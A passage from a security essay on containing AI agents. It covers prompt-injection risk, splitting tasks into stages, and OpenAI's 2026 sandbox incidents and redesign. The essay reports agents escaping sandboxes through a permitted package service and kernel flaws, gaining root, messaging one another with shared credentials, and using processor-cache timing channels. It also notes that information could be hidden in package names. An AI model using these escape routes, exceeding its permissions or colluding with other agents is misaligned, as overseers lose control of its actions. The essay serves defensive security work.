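That ranking suits an agent with little access of its own. For an agent with a powerful token, injection or a narrower token should also be mandatory, because the network rule has to permit the site where the token works and so gives no protection there.

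### Splitting the work into stages

A thief who relies on injected instructions needs an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If no stage of the work has all three, an instruction hidden in a package can't make the agent send out the source code. The repair in /work might be divided like this:

| Stage | Private data | Untrusted text | Network |
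|---|---|---|---|
| Download packages | None | Package descriptions | Package sites |
| Repair and test | Source code | Packages and comments | None |
| Upload the repair | Source code and a token | The repair itself | One repository |

The last stage appears to have all three. It is safe only if a fixed program uploads the repair without running it or showing it to a model, so that any instructions in the repair have no effect at that point. A person still has to check the repair for secrets if the repository is public.

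Sandlock's pipelines can enforce such a division between processes. The harness must also start a new model session for each stage, as Zhang and colleagues do for each task. Even in the second stage, the harness sends text to the model provider.

The division works least well when the agent discovers halfway through a repair that it needs another package. Its request passes from the stage with the source code to the stage with network access, and the agent could hide information in the package's name. A fixed list of packages prevents this, but some repairs will fail because the package they need isn't on the list.

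Stages also do less against a model that breaks rules to finish its task, because removing untrusted text doesn't remove its reason for breaking them. OpenAI's July 2026 incident involved this kind of rule-breaking.

### The package service in OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the environment in which it was testing models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Each run had its own container with a shell, Python and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. Containers used internal copies of packages instead of contacting public package sites, including copies served by a product called Artifactory. Some workloads could read web pages through a cache with central rules, and others were supposed to have no internet access.

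This design was reasonable and followed much of the advice above. It let an agent install software without a direct internet connection. But the package service itself had to reach the internet to fetch packages, and many workloads shared it. In July, models under evaluation reached the internet through this permitted service.

In one case, an agent gained root on the virtual machine beneath its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. Keeping those controls separate from the container was therefore useful even after the container had failed.

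Some of the misuse didn't involve a flaw. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for fetching packages. In May, agents on separate tasks used those credentials to leave one another messages in the package service. The credentials were valid and the service accepted the files, so a permission check would not have blocked them.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws the general lesson that an allowlist gives a workload the reach of every destination it can take over. In the notation of the containment argument, let A(P) be the services that P may contact:

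reach(P) = A(P) ∪ reach(s), for every service s in A(P) that P can misuse

Even when A(P) contains only a package service, P can reach the internet if the service has internet access and P can misuse it. It is easier to check whether the service has internet access than whether P can misuse it, because internet access depends on a few network rules instead of all the service's code.

The permitted service was the main route to the internet, but container isolation failed too. As well as the agent with root on its virtual machine, the full technical report describes agents that used a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw on 19 July to get from one of the package service's containers to root on the machine it ran on. This makes it hard to maintain that the design of the sandboxes wasn't the problem, as The Stack concluded from OpenAI's disclosures before the report appeared.

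OpenAI's first repairs addressed particular weaknesses. On 5 and 6 July, before it understood the extent of the problem, it removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions it knew about and restricted the requests that agents could make. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again on 8 July. The service still had flaws unknown to OpenAI and could still reach the internet.

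### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in that research environment to run in a microVM and at first refused all outbound connections. It also blocked the package service there and later removed it completely. The longer-term design has three main parts:

- **Virtual machines.** Untrusted or high-risk code from a model must run in a virtual machine, which restricts its access to the host and the surrounding systems.
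- **Two network layers.** One set of controls applies at the sandbox and an independent set applies across the cluster, the group of machines on which the sandboxes run. Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.
- **Supporting services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, so that none of them offers a less protected way out.

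OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a testable aim, that a single compromise of a workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also requires stronger isolation for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. That rule would seem to cover a package service that accepts requests from agents, so the service would be confined as well as the agents. OpenAI has also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it isn't using them.

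### Could seccomp or MAC have replaced the redesign?

Each change addresses a different failure, so the answer varies.

| Change | Could a stricter seccomp or MAC policy replace it? |
|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Partly, by blocking kernel interfaces that the workload doesn't need |
| Network controls at the sandbox | Mostly, while the kernel is sound |
| Network controls across the cluster | No |
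| Hardened or replaced services | No, though MAC could limit what a compromised service does |

A strict filter might have kept agents from reaching some kernel flaws, but not those in interfaces that ordinary packages need, so it couldn't fully replace a second kernel. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* says bluntly that "containers don't contain".

MAC is a good substitute for the sandbox's own network layer. Recent versions of AppArmor can limit a process to one address and port, so a profile could have allowed only the package service. But an agent with root on the machine and control of its kernel can remove that restriction, while the cluster's controls stay in place because they run elsewhere.

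No policy on the agent's container could have fixed the package service. The agent connected to an approved address through an ordinary socket, which a correct policy would allow. Seccomp can't read the request, and AppArmor and SELinux don't inspect its contents.

A MAC policy on the service itself would have been more useful. It could have stopped the service from starting unexpected programs or reading files unrelated to packages, but the service would still have had the keys and connections it needs for its normal work. A firewall that let the service contact only a few package sites would have limited its network access more directly, though data could still have left through any of those sites that accepts uploads.

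The most reliable change is to give the agents a package collection with no internet connection and have it filled by a separate machine they can't contact. An agent that took over the collection would then gain only packages, and it would still have to wait for any that nobody had copied.

### From July to October

OpenAI later applied this idea to the web. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline environment for training its most advanced models. Models there learn to browse on a stored copy of web pages, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). A model still found a way out on 20 September through a mistake in the network configuration. OpenAI paused this training and resumed it on 1 October.

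During the pause, OpenAI had its own models attack the environment, which still had some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the testing agents found flaws in almost every one of these services, each giving limited internet access. Few people would think of these services as routes to the internet, and OpenAI had already done one round of removing such routes. It patched the flaws and tightened the network limits further.

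The agents also escaped from virtual machines. This supports a warning quoted in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent skilled at cyberattacks. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also reports that agents could communicate through the timing of a shared processor cache. No file, socket or system call rule covers that channel, because each agent uses only memory it is allowed to use. Running the stages of a sensitive task on separate machines would remove the shared cache.

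OpenAI says its testing agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is narrower than saying they found no route at all, and it depends on the monitors. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed monitoring alongside sandboxing, alignment and safeguards that block misuse.

Monitoring is at least an attempt to judge purpose. OpenAI's system checks a model's actions and, where available, its written reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what the warning signs looked like.

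An alert also has to lead to action. Axios reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to the agents' message board but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.
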